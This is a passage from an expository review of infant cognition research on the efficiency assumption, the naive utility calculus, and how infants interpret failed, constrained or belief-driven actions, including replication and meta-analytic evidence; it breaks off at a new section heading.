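The third experiment tests another explanation for the first experiment's result. In the first, the tall barriers were 3, 5 and 6 units high and the jumps over them were 6.5, 8.5 and 9.5, so the ball always went exactly 3.5 units higher than the barrier. The low jump at test kept to this margin and the high one didn't, so infants might have responded to the broken pattern without considering effort. Infants in the third experiment couldn't have learned the pattern, because before the test they had only seen the ball jump when nothing was in its way. They still looked longer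 at the high jump. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants expect an agent to move efficiently once it meets an obstacle, even if it has moved inefficiently before.

The main evidence that infants weren't just enjoying the high jump is weaker than the table suggests. It is the difference between the first two experiments, which had a p-value of 0.042. When the researchers removed one unusually influential infant, the p-value rose to 0.081. The evidence for the preference for looking at the high jump over a real obstacle is much stronger, since the preference appeared in two separate groups.

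Liu and Spelke are also cautious about the word "cost." Their infants may have been comparing only the length or curviness of the two paths, with no idea of physical work, let alone the mental effort of planning. And since the infants saw just two jumps, the results show that they expect the less costly of two options, but not that they expect the least costly one possible.

### Reasoning about facts or about minds

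The title of Gergely and colleagues' 1995 paper, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, makes a bold claim. The *intentional stance* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Critics objected that the infants had shown an expectation about a path, which is not the same as attributing an intention. By 1997 Gergely and Csibra agreed that an explanation without mental states fit the results equally well, and they came to prefer it.

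The teleological stance explains an action by its goal and the agent's circumstances, without referring to what the agent wants or believes. It leads to the same predictions as an explanation based on wants and beliefs unless the agent is wrong about something. Csibra argues that, until then, attributing mental states only adds work.

In their 1998 paper, Csibra and Gergely think that children's teleological explanations come before their mental ones. On their account, children first explain actions by real goals and obstacles, and later extend the scheme to imaginary ones, which they place in the agent's head. They compare this to mathematicians extending the real numbers to the complex numbers so that every number would have a square root. They also considered two alternatives. Teleological explanations might be shorthand for mental ones, with "to get to the other side" short for "because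 it wanted to get to the other side." Or children might start with mental explanations and later notice that people's actions usually end in what they intended.

One of their arguments is that infants passed the jumping test at nine months, long before the age at which there was any accepted sign that they think about beliefs. The other is that a preverbal infant can only find out what someone wants by working out what outcome would make sense of the person's action. If that is right, attributing a desire already requires teleological reasoning, so teleological reasoning can't come from attributing desires.

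The obvious way to test whether infants reason from the facts or from the agent's beliefs is to give the agent a false belief. Suppose an agent has jumped over a wall many times, and someone removes the wall while the agent isn't looking. Infants who reason from the facts should expect the agent to go straight, while those who reason from its beliefs should expect it to jump where the wall used to be, at least on its next trip.

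Researchers have run similar tests with agents who are wrong about where an object is, and Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds take such false beliefs into account. Csibra and Gergely accept that even seven-month-olds may represent what someone else believes. They consider it an open question whether infants under a year old can use those beliefs to judge whether an action is efficient, as the jumping experiments would require.

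Even passing these tests doesn't settle the argument. Zawidzki argues that infants who pass have an improved version of the teleological stance and lack anything with the core properties of a belief. It isn't clear what behavior in an infant who can't talk would disprove this.

Csibra and Gergely also proposed a test with autistic children, who often have trouble with tasks about beliefs. If teleological reasoning were only an abbreviation of reasoning about minds, these children should have trouble with the jumping film too. In 2003 Csibra cited two studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes much as other people do. This counts against the shorthand view, but only indirectly, because an older child may have learned to get the right answer in a way that infants don't.

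The two sides disagree less about the efficiency assumption itself. Gergely and Csibra hold that both stances use the same principle, and the only difference is whether the observer applies it to the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. An observer who can apply it only to the world as it is could not explain why someone looking for coffee opens one empty cupboard after another, because opening them is not an efficient way to get coffee from where it really is.

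### How well the results hold up

Most of these experiments tested about 20 infants per group, so the individual results could be flukes. Wik pooled 15 papers with a total of 1,020 infants between about three and 15 months old. In the 36 experimental conditions, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. In the 17 control conditions, where the agent had been inefficient from the start, the average was −0.07 and not reliably different from zero.

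The control result helps explain the 1995 puzzle. If infants in the control groups were responding only to what was visually new, they should have looked longer at the straight path, making the pooled effect clearly negative. With 283 infants, a sizable preference for the new path would probably have shown up. Wik takes this as evidence that infants stop making predictions about an agent whose actions make no sense, at least while its situation stays the same.

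However, the 0.43 figure is probably too high. In both kinds of condition, the less precise studies tended to have more extreme results, as one would expect if small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished. The largest effect came from a group of 14 infants. The experimental results also varied much more than chance would explain, from −0.42 to 2.75.

Kunin and colleagues pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants and found an average effect size of 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.37. This means infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. One test showed signs of publication bias, but another didn't. Correcting for it lowered the estimate to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method, both still reliably above zero.

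Their collection is broader than Wik's because it also covers expectations about physical objects, such as whether a ball will fall. It doesn't include any of the original wall-jumping papers from 1995 to 2003, so its result doesn't depend on them. The two collections share some later studies, including Liu and Spelke's.

Kunin and colleagues mainly asked whether infants' surprise is just a response to visual novelty. If it were, anything that strengthens one response should strengthen the other. They found that infants who had lost interest more quickly in the first part of an experiment looked longer at visually new events, but not at unexpected ones. This is good evidence that infants respond to more than what has changed on the screen. It can't show that they respond to inefficiency in the jumping films, because the analysis combined those films with floating balls and many other scenes.

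Wik found larger effects in older infants, while Kunin and colleagues found smaller effects in older infants. These findings may not conflict, because Wik's trend comes mostly from the 12- to 14-month-olds, whose average effect was 0.83, and disappears without them. Kunin and colleagues included no one over 12 months. For infants of about three and a half months, Wik's average effect was only 0.19 and not reliably above zero.

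A study would need roughly 65 infants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, if each infant's two looking times are about as strongly correlated as in Wik's data. With 30 infants, it would miss the effect more often than not. Sirois and colleagues had 30 when they failed to find Woodward's effect, so chance is a more plausible explanation for that failure than the more optimistic figure from Mascaro and Kovács suggested.

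Larger samples are easier to get if families can take part from home. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) compared laboratory studies with the same studies run over video calls, including a version of Liu and Spelke's experiment. The two methods gave comparable results. Films of jumping agents should suit video calls well, since they were already animations on a screen.

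At least one famous finding about infants has not held up in a larger test. ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same experiment together, found no sign that infants prefer a character who helps another to one who hinders. The experiment measured which character infants choose, so it provides little evidence about whether they expect efficient action. But the preference for helpers had also seemed well supported when the evidence came from small studies.

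Some support for the efficiency assumption comes from imitation rather than looking times. In an experiment by Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light box by leaning over and touching it with her forehead, and a week later 67% of them did the same. Gergely and colleagues repeated this in 2002 with a model who pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a blanket. When she left her hands free on the table, 69% of the infants used their heads. When she needed both hands to hold the blanket, only a minority did.

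The efficiency assumption explains why infants copied the model's use of her forehead more often when her hands were free. When her hands were full, using her forehead was her best option, but the infants had free hands and no reason to do the same. When her hands were free and she still used her forehead, infants may have suspected that doing so had some advantage. Another possible explanation is that resting the hands on a table makes it easier to lean forward, and only the model with free hands showed infants how to do that.

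## Inferring how much someone wants a thing from what they pay for it

An observer can use the efficiency assumption to rank the ways of reaching a goal, but not the goals themselves. The assumption can't predict whether a figure would get over a much higher wall to reach the ball or settle for something easier to reach. That depends on how much the figure values the ball compared with the effort of getting it.

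Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that people make this comparison from an early age. On their account, observers assume that an agent gives each plan a utility,

$$U(a, s) = R(s) - C(a),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward of reaching outcome $s$ and $C(a)$ is the cost of the actions $a$ that lead there. The agent acts only if some plan has a positive utility, and it chooses the plan whose utility is highest. The efficiency assumption follows from this. Once the outcome is fixed, the reward is the same for every route, so the best route is the cheapest.

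The calculus is called "naive" because it describes how people think others make decisions, not how others actually make them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that people often fail to maximize utility. They compare the calculus to everyday intuitions about physics, which are wrong in detail but accurate enough to be useful in daily life.

The calculus also needs a default assumption, because a figure that jumps a wall might just like jumping. The proposal is that people first try to explain behavior as effort spent to reach a rewarding outcome, and consider that the agent likes the action itself only if that explanation fails.

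### What a refused wall reveals

Suppose a figure has two friends, a square and a triangle, who sometimes stand behind walls. The figure jumps a low wall to reach the square but turns back at a medium one. It jumps the medium wall to reach the triangle but turns back at a high one. If staying put is worth zero, each jump shows that the friend is worth more than the wall costs, and each refusal shows the opposite:

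$$C_{\text{low}} < R_{\text{square}} < C_{\text{medium}}, \qquad C_{\text{medium}} < R_{\text{triangle}} < C_{\text{high}}.$$

The triangle is therefore worth more than the square. The observer only needs to know which walls are harder to jump, not exactly how hard each one is.

The refusals matter as much as the jumps. Without them, the observer would know only that the figure wants the square enough to jump a low wall and the triangle enough to jump a medium one. The figure might have been willing to jump a much higher wall for the square.

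A figure that turns back at the high wall may be unable to jump it. This weakens the evidence for an upper limit on the triangle's value, since nobody has seen the figure clear that wall. But the ranking still holds, because it depends on the medium wall, which the figure has shown it can jump.

A ranking is enough to predict which friend the figure will visit when both are equally easy to reach. When they aren't, the observer needs to know how much the figure values each one. If the walls take 2, 4 and 6 units of effort to jump, the square is worth between 2 and 4 units and the triangle between 4 and 6. If the triangle is then behind the medium wall and the square is in the open, the triangle is worth less than 2 units after subtracting the effort of the jump, while the square is worth more than 2. The figure should therefore visit the square even though it prefers the triangle.

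### Three experiments with ten-month-olds

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants films of an agent that either jumped a barrier to reach a target or refused to. In each scene, one of two targets bounced and made a noise, and the agent started toward it. A barrier then dropped in the way. The agent looked up at the barrier and either made a pleased "Mmmm!" and jumped, or made a neutral "Hmmm..." and went back. It jumped and refused equally often for both targets, so infants couldn't tell which one it preferred from how often it reached each target or how pleased it sounded.

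In the test, both targets stood on level ground at the same distance, and the agent went to one of them. The later experiments replaced the barriers with ramps, then with gaps in the floor.

| What varied | Infants | Agent chooses the target it had paid less for | Agent chooses the target it had paid more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
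| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the agent chose the target it had made less effort to reach. The difference across all 80 infants was 0.42 standard deviations, about the same as Wik's average for inefficient actions. The p-values for the three experiments were between 0.015 and 0.019. The last two experiments used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, but their p-values would still be under 0.05 if doubled to allow for this.

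The experiments used barriers, ramps and gaps to test which features of an action infants use to infer how much an agent wants its target. A jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster, so infants in the first experiment might have been tracking distance or speed. The ramps ruled this out, but the agent still had to go higher and face a bigger obstacle to reach the target it preferred. With the gaps there was no obstacle, and every jump had the same height and duration. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants were responding to something abstract, such as effort or force, rather than to any one visible feature. Infants in the last experiment may also have been responding to risk, since a wider gap is easier to fall into and they had first watched a ball roll into each gap and shatter.

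### Danger as a cost

In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) tested risk separately by varying the depth of a trench instead of its width. The agent made the same jump and landed safely each time, so the only difference was how far it could have fallen. Thirteen-month-olds saw it jump a medium-deep trench for one target but only a shallow one for the other. They later looked longer when it chose the target for which it had risked less (24.6 versus 21.5 seconds, p = 0.039).

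Two more experiments tested whether infants expect agents to avoid danger. The agent chose between two similar targets, one behind a shallow trench and one behind a deep one. Thirteen-month-olds looked longer when it jumped the deep trench than when it jumped the shallow one (26.5 versus 21.6 seconds). When a star appeared over each trench in turn, they looked longer at the star over the shallow trench, so a general preference for deep trenches doesn't explain the result.

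These infants had also seen a ball shatter in the deeper trenches, so they might have learned during the experiment that deep trenches are bad. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment over video calls with a soft ball that sprang back into shape. Infants of 12 to 15 months still looked longer at the deep jump (22.4 versus 17.6 seconds).

Danger can enter the calculus in two ways. Observers might simply subtract a penalty for danger along with the effort. Or they might average over what could happen:

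$$U(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,R(s) - C(a).$$

Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the effort of jumping is worth −1, and the agent falls one time in ten. If falling into the shallow trench is worth −20, the jump has a utility of 9 − 2 − 1 = 6. If falling into the deep trench is worth −100, the utility is 9 − 10 − 1 = −2, and the agent should stay where it is. An infant who reasons like this has to consider a fall that never happens in the film. The experiments can't distinguish this reasoning from the simple penalty, because both would produce the same looking times.

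### Choosing between equal goals

The calculus should also work in the other direction. An observer should expect an agent to choose whichever of two equally valued goals takes less effort, and to choose the more valued goal when both take the same effort.

*Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) tested both predictions with ten-month-olds, 24 in each experiment. In the first experiment, an agent repeatedly chose a banana over a strawberry, then had a choice between one banana and three. Infants looked for an average of 19.3 seconds when it took three and 15.0 seconds when it took one (p = 0.058), so if anything, the larger helping surprised them more.

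This is odd because infants of the same age crawl toward the container with more crackers when choosing for themselves. They may not assume that others want more of a good thing. But three bananas together were also new to them, and that alone could have made them look longer.

In the second experiment, the agent jumped a low wall for bananas on one side and a high wall for bananas on the other. When bananas then appeared on both sides, infants looked only slightly longer if the agent jumped the high wall (29.9 versus 27.1 seconds, p = 0.22). The researchers suspected that sound effects had kept drawing infants back to the screen, so they repeated the experiment without sound. This time infants looked longer if the agent jumped the low wall (25.5 versus 21.0 seconds), but the difference was again not statistically significant.

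Older infants do better. In *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?* (Scott and Baillargeon, 2013), 16-month-olds watched a woman take each of two identical toy pigs equally often. One pig then went into an open container and the other under a transparent cover, which she would have to lift off. Infants looked longer when she reached for the covered pig than when she reached for the other one (19.7 versus 13.7 seconds). Other infants saw the containers turned so that one pig was easier for the woman to reach but not for the infant, and they too looked longer when she reached for the pig that was harder for her to get.

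Another group of infants had seen the woman always choose an apple over a pig. When the apple was under the cover, these infants looked longer if she took the pig, so they expected her to make a small extra effort for the toy she preferred.

The study also included a test of mental effort. Both pigs were under covers, but the woman could see through one of the covers. Infants looked longer when she reached for the pig she couldn't see. This may not show that infants consider mental effort, since they may just expect people to reach for things that are in view. The effects were all about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly three times Wik's average, and came from groups of eight infants, so they are probably too large.

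*Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues, 2024) measured predictions instead of surprise. An agent set off toward two identical balls, one nearer than the other, and the film froze before it was clear which ball the agent would approach. An eye tracker recorded where 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months looked next. Of the time they spent looking at the two balls, 61% went to the nearer one, reliably more than half. When there were no balls, only doors in the same places, the nearer door got 54%, which was not reliably more than half.

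The evidence is weaker than it looks because the planned direct comparison of 61% with 54%, the best test of whether the balls made a difference, showed no reliable difference. Infants might also have looked for a ball near the agent and stopped at the first one they found, without comparing any costs.

Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) report a clearer result in *Better Together*. Two agents had to clear blocks from one of two paths to reach their apples. Each agent needed three pushes to move a large block on one path, but only one push to move a small block on the other. Fourteen-month-olds looked longer when the agents took the harder path (10.3 versus 8.1 seconds, p = 0.018).

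| Age | Study | What made one option cheaper | Did infants expect the agent to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Schlingloff and colleagues | Lower wall | No reliable sign in two experiments |
| 10 months | Liu and colleagues | Shallower trench | Yes in the laboratory, no over video calls |
| 12 to 15 months | Liu and colleagues | Shallower trench | Yes, in two experiments |
| 14 months | Vizmathy and colleagues | Smaller blocks, fewer pushes | Yes |
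| 14 to 16 months | Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues | Shorter path | In one of two planned analyses |
| 16 months | Scott and Baillargeon | Fewer steps, or an object in view | Yes, in both experiments |

Age is the obvious explanation for this pattern. The best evidence comes from the trench films, because both age groups saw the same ones. The older infants' tendency to look longer at the deep jump was reliably stronger than the younger infants' (p = 0.015).

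The tasks differed in other ways too. Scott and Baillargeon's infants had good reason to think that the woman didn't mind which pig she got. In the banana films, the agent had always jumped higher for the bananas on one side. Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that infants may have decided that the banana behind the high wall was worth more, which would make choosing it unsurprising. This would reconcile their result with the utility calculus, but it also shows how hard the calculus is to refute, since a large enough reward can justify any amount of effort.

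They also suggest that ten-month-olds may not compare options at all. Infants might treat an agent's effort as a sign of what it values, but have no expectation about which option it will choose when one takes more effort than the other. That would fit both the researchers' own results and those of the 2017 experiments, but it would mean that the infants in 2017 weren't using the utility calculus. An observer who uses the calculus infers value from effort by asking what the agent would have done if it had valued the target more or less, and this requires predicting choices from the effort each option takes. Infants who can't do that must be using something simpler, such as a rule that agents prefer whatever they worked harder to reach.

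In 2017, Liu and colleagues compared their model with simpler ones that tracked only costs, only rewards or particular visible cues. Only the full model could account for both their results and earlier findings, but the comparison did not include the later failures at ten months. The evidence that infants weigh rewards against costs is much better for those over a year old than for younger ones.

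### Can't or won't

Even an observer who uses the calculus perfectly learns only the difference between reward and cost. If Sally climbs a wall to get a cookie, she may love cookies or find climbing easy. *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) tested whether five- and six-year-olds can separate reward from cost.

In one experiment, a puppet named Ernie took a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on a short box. When the banana was on a tall box that was tiring to climb, he took the watermelon. He had chosen each fruit once, but 12 of 16 children said he liked bananas more. In a control condition, the fruit was on the table beside the boxes, so neither choice required climbing, and only 7 of 16 children said he liked bananas more.

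In another experiment, children knew what two puppets liked and had to work out which one couldn't climb. Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, and Grover liked both equally. When both treats were on the short box, each puppet took the cookie. When the cookie was on the tall box, each took the cracker without trying to climb. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. Grover had no reason to climb even if he could, but Cookie Monster did, so something must have stopped him.

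Children can also set up a test like this themselves. They had to place a cookie and a cracker, one on a tall box and one on a short box, to find out whether a puppet could climb. The puppet was either Cookie Monster or Grover, each with his own favorite, and 14 of 16 children put the puppet's favorite on the tall box. If the favorite had been on the short box, the puppet would have taken it whether or not he could climb.

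Two-year-olds use similar reasoning to judge character. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), which Jara-Ettinger and colleagues summarize in their 2016 review, toddlers watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try while another needed several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the clumsy one to be nicer. A refusal shows only that the puppet didn't care enough about helping to make the effort. Helping would have taken the competent puppet very little effort, so it can't have cared much, whereas the clumsy puppet may have cared a good deal and still found the effort too great.

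Agents can also be wrong about what they will get. The same review describes experiments in which two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck." Four-year-olds could tell that this puppet had never tried rambutan before. Its choice showed what it expected to like, which is poor evidence of what it will choose next time.

### When someone else's costs count

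Many actions make sense only if the agent cares about what another agent gains and gives up. By 14 months, infants seem able to add up the effort of two partners. When two animated agents passed a ball to each other through a wall, infants looked longer if the pair could have taken a shorter route overall, even though each agent had taken the shortest path for its own part.

Infants also seem to expect agents to work together even when working separately would be easier. In a second experiment by Vizmathy and colleagues, the harder path had one big block that the agents had to push together. Each agent still needed three pushes instead of one, but infants now looked longer when the agents took the easy path and worked separately (7.5 versus 6.0 seconds, p = 0.024). Infants may think that agents find cooperation rewarding in itself. If so, they should still expect agents to choose the easier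 of two joint tasks. A third experiment found no sign of this, but it compared two pushes with three, a difference that may have been too small for infants to notice.

Helping fits into the calculus if the helper's reward depends on how well off the other agent is:

$$U_{\text{helper}} = \alpha\,U_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{helper}},$$

where $\alpha$ is positive for someone who wants to help and negative for someone who wants to hinder. On this definition, help includes making a task easier for someone who could have managed alone.

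Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, found no evidence that 12-month-olds understand helping this way. Infants first watched a helper clear obstacles so that another agent could take a shorter path to a strawberry. In the test, the helper moved an obstacle that either was or wasn't in the other agent's way, and infants looked about equally long in both cases (16.4 and 15.9 seconds). Infants in a control experiment looked much longer when the other agent took an unnecessary detour to the strawberry (17.3 versus 10.0 seconds), which shows that infants understood what it wanted.

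Infants this young may still respond to how hard a task is. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reports this preference in 16-month-olds, who watched agents struggle to push boulders up hills. But agents are also more likely to fail at harder tasks, so toddlers may value help because it makes success possible rather than because it saves effort.

At three, children did somewhat better. When asked which of two characters had helped, they chose the one who had opened a shorter path only a little more often than chance (61% of the time when the other had done something irrelevant, and 64% when the other had blocked the way). When the children themselves had to move one of two rocks to help a character reach an apple, they showed no reliable preference for the rock that blocked the shorter path. Moving either rock let the character get to an apple, so the children may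 have counted either as helping.

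## How observers explain failed, obstructed and inefficient actions

Suppose a man carries a cup toward a table and it ends up in pieces on the floor. Adults don't assume he wanted to break it, because his hand might have slipped, someone might have bumped into him, or he might have thought the table was closer than it was. An observer who treated every outcome as a goal would conclude that he wanted to break the cup. An observer who relied only on the utility calculus would make the same mistake, and might also infer that he wanted it broken enough to cross the room.

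An observer who expects people to act efficiently needs explanations such as failure, obstacles and wrong information to make sense of much of what they do. Infants seem able to use some of these explanations much earlier than others.

### Failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried five simple actions and failed at all of them. For example, he pulled at the ends of a dumbbell, but his hand slipped off before the dumbbell came apart, and he aimed a stick at a button and missed. He tried each action three times, failing in a slightly different way each time, and never said or showed that anything had gone wrong. Then the children got the objects to play with.

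Children who had seen only the adult's failed attempts did what he had been trying to do in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for children who had seen him succeed. The rate was only 24% for children who had seen no demonstration, and 20% for those who had seen him handle the objects without attempting any of the five actions. Each group had just ten children, but the gap is large. The children who had seen only failures also went straight to the right action instead of finding it by trial and error.

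The failed attempts might have taught children only about the objects, since tugging at both ends of a dumbbell draws attention to the ends and could lead a curious child to pull them. Meltzoff therefore ran a second experiment, in which 30 children saw a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and 30 saw mechanical pincers make the same movements. Of the children who watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. Both groups had watched closely, so attention to the ends can't explain the difference. But children may just copy people more readily than machines, whatever they think each was trying to do.

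Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, report that other researchers replicated this result with infants at 15 and 18 months but not at 12 months. They point out that the task requires infants to imagine an outcome they have never seen and then produce it, so a 12-month-old could fail and still understand what the adult wanted.

*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Brandone and Wellman, 2009) made the task easier by measuring looking times. Infants watched an actor reach over a barrier for a ball and either get it or fall short. Ten- and 12-month-olds treated both kinds of reach as aimed at the ball, while eight-month-olds did so only when the reach succeeded. Hamlin, Newman and Wynn (2009), however, reported that eight-month-olds can infer a goal that an actor never achieves. The two studies used different displays, so the age at which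 infants start to understand failure probably depends on how clear the attempt is.

### Unwilling or unable

Whether an adult drops a toy or refuses to hand it over, the infant doesn't get it. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling versus unable*, tested whether infants react differently to the two. An adult passed toys to infants, but sometimes she teased them with a toy or kept it to play with, and sometimes she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reacted more impatiently when she was unwilling to give them the toy than when she dropped it, for example by reaching for it or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of reacting differently.

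This evidence is useful because it comes from how infants behave toward a real person, rather than from a few extra seconds of looking at a film. It suggests that nine-month-olds can distinguish what someone is trying to do from what happens. However, teasing and dropping also look different, and infants may just dislike teasing. The adult refused and failed in several ways, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

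An observer inferring preferences needs to make the same distinction. Keeping the toy is evidence that the adult would rather have it than give it away. But the infant learns nothing about how much she values the toy when she drops it by accident, and an observer who counted the accident as a choice would misjudge her preferences.

### Constraints that the observer doesn't share

Gergely and colleagues' 2002 head-touch experiment is the best-known evidence that infants excuse an odd action when the agent had no better option. Infants were much less likely to copy the head touch when the model had needed her hands to hold a blanket (21% did) than when her hands were free.

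In 2011, Paulus and colleagues developed the simpler explanation that infants copy whatever movements they can match to their own, such as leaning forward on their hands. They tested 95 infants in five conditions that varied how efficient the action was and how easily infants could match it, and concluded that ease of matching mattered more.

Defenders of the original account replied with new experiments. Király, Csibra and Gergely found in 2013 that 14-month-olds copied an unusual way of doing something only if an adult had addressed them while demonstrating it. If infants copied any movement they could match, it shouldn't have mattered whether the adult was addressing them. But the finding also changes the original account, because it means that infants treat the demonstration partly as a lesson, as well as working out whether the action was efficient.

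Schwier and colleagues' own experiment avoids the problem of posture. An adult made a toy dog walk up to a house and jump in through the chimney. The door was locked for half of the 32 infants and wide open for the other half. All the infants then had a turn with the dog while the door was open. Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the dog pass up an open door used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen it find the door locked. Infants moved the dog by hand in both conditions, so neither demonstration was easier to copy.

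The result is more impressive because the infants were only 12 months old, but it is not very robust. The two groups did not differ reliably on the infants' first turn, and the effect came almost entirely from the second. Most infants in both groups also put the dog through the door at some point. The infants may have needed to see the demonstration twice, or the effect may be smaller than it looks.

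### Ignorance and false beliefs

A person who is wrong about the facts can act sensibly and still seem to waste effort. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, tested whether infants allow for this. A woman hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box opposite a yellow one. Infants then saw one of four events before the woman reached into one of the boxes.

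| What infants saw | Where the toy is | Where she thinks it is | Reach that infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches the yellow box move and return | Green box | Green box | Yellow box |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow box | Yellow box | Green box |
| The toy moves to the yellow box while she can't see | Yellow box | Green box | Yellow box |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box, but doesn't see it move back | Green box | Yellow box | Green box |

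In every case, infants looked longer when she reached into the box that she had no reason to think held the toy. They can't just have expected her to reach for the toy's real location, since in the last two rows they looked longer when she reached there. Nor can they have expected her to repeat her earlier reaches, because she had always reached into the green box before.

Infants could still have used a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them," without any idea of what a belief is. Onishi and Baillargeon thought this unlikely because they had found that infants can also predict where someone will search when she has to infer an object's location from clues. Each new finding requires another rule, while a single idea of belief would explain all the findings.

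Other researchers have suggested that infants' own memories are responsible. In *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, Falck, Brinck and Lindgren (2014) propose that infants take more interest in events that someone else is watching, and so remember them better. Infants would then be more surprised to see an event again if the agent had missed it the first time, whatever the agent believed. Falck and colleagues think this explains a well-known result with seven-month-olds, but accept that it can't by itself explain Onishi and Baillargeon's, which compared two hiding places. Other people's influence on infants' memory may also weaken with age. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025), another person's false belief seemed to distort nine-month-olds' own memory of where an object was, but not 18-month-olds'.

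A bigger problem is that the original finding is hard to repeat. It came from 56 infants, with only seven for each combination of event and reach. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, tested two modified versions with 43 and 79 infants aged 17 to 20 months. The second followed Onishi and Baillargeon's advice on making the woman's ignorance clearer. Infants looked about as long when she reached where she believed the toy was (21.0 and 18.1 seconds in the two versions) as when she reached where it really was (18.3 and 16.5 seconds). The small differences are in the opposite direction from the original result.

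Powell and colleagues also repeated a helping task with 94 infants of the same age. A woman put a toy tiger in one of two boxes and left. Someone else moved it to the other box and locked both. When the woman came back and tugged at the wrong box, 63% of infants opened the other box for her. To do this, they had to realize that she wanted the tiger and not the box. They may have understood that she believed the tiger was still in the first box, but noticing that she didn't know where it was would have been enough.

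The same distinction could explain the looking times. An infant who knows only that someone is ignorant has no reason to expect her to search one box rather than the other, so the infant should look equally long whichever box she reaches for.

Another influential study, by Southgate, Senju and Csibra in 2007, recorded where 25-month-olds looked before an agent with a false belief began to search. Its result has been even harder to replicate. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed replications, one with 48 children and one with 78. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 160 more, from a team that included two of the original authors. Only about half of the children looked to the right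 place even when they didn't need to consider a false belief, so the method may not measure children's predictions.

In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) of the ManyBabies consortium then asked a simpler question, whether people's eye movements depend on whether an agent knows something. They showed participants an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other character was hiding. As predicted, the 703 adults looked ahead to the correct exit when the chaser knew which one to take. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked toward the correct exit in both cases, and more strongly when the chaser didn't know.

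No obvious theory predicts this. Zimmer, who helped run the study, suggests that the timing of the films or the difficulty of the task may explain it, since other experiments show that toddlers notice what people know. The study didn't test whether toddlers understand false beliefs, but a method that can't show that they distinguish knowledge from ignorance is unlikely to reveal anything subtler.

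Some evidence from other methods is more encouraging. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers preferred an agent who had tried to help someone get a toy but failed because of a false belief about where it was. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that by about 18 months children notice when someone has missed something important. The evidence that they also work out what the person mistakenly believes is much weaker than it seemed in 2005. An observer who notices only that someone has missed something could forgive them for searching in the wrong place but couldn't predict that they would search there.

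### Personal style

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, propose that people judge an action by comparing it with how that agent usually moves, rather than with the best possible route. In their first experiment, adults quickly learned an agent's quirks and ignored them when working out what it was trying to do. In the second, adults described agents' behavior in their own words. Whether they gave a reason for an unnecessary movement depended on how efficient the agent was by its own standards, not on how efficient the path was objectively.

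One way to write this idea is to subtract the agent's usual waste from the waste in a particular action:

$$\text{waste to explain} = \big(C(a) - C(a^*)\big) - b_i,$$

where $C(a)$ is the cost of what the agent did, $C(a^*)$ is the cost of the most efficient alternative, and $b_i$ is how much agent $i$ usually wastes. Suppose two people cross a room in 13 steps when 10 would do. If one of them always weaves about and usually wastes three steps, there is nothing to explain. If the other normally walks in a straight line, the three extra steps probably had a purpose, such as avoiding a wet patch on the floor.

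An observer can make this correction only after watching someone for a while, preferably when the person's goal is obvious. The correction can also remove evidence of a real preference. If someone takes a longer route home every day because they like the smell of a bakery along the way, an observer who treats the detour as a habit will miss that reason.

### Movement as the goal

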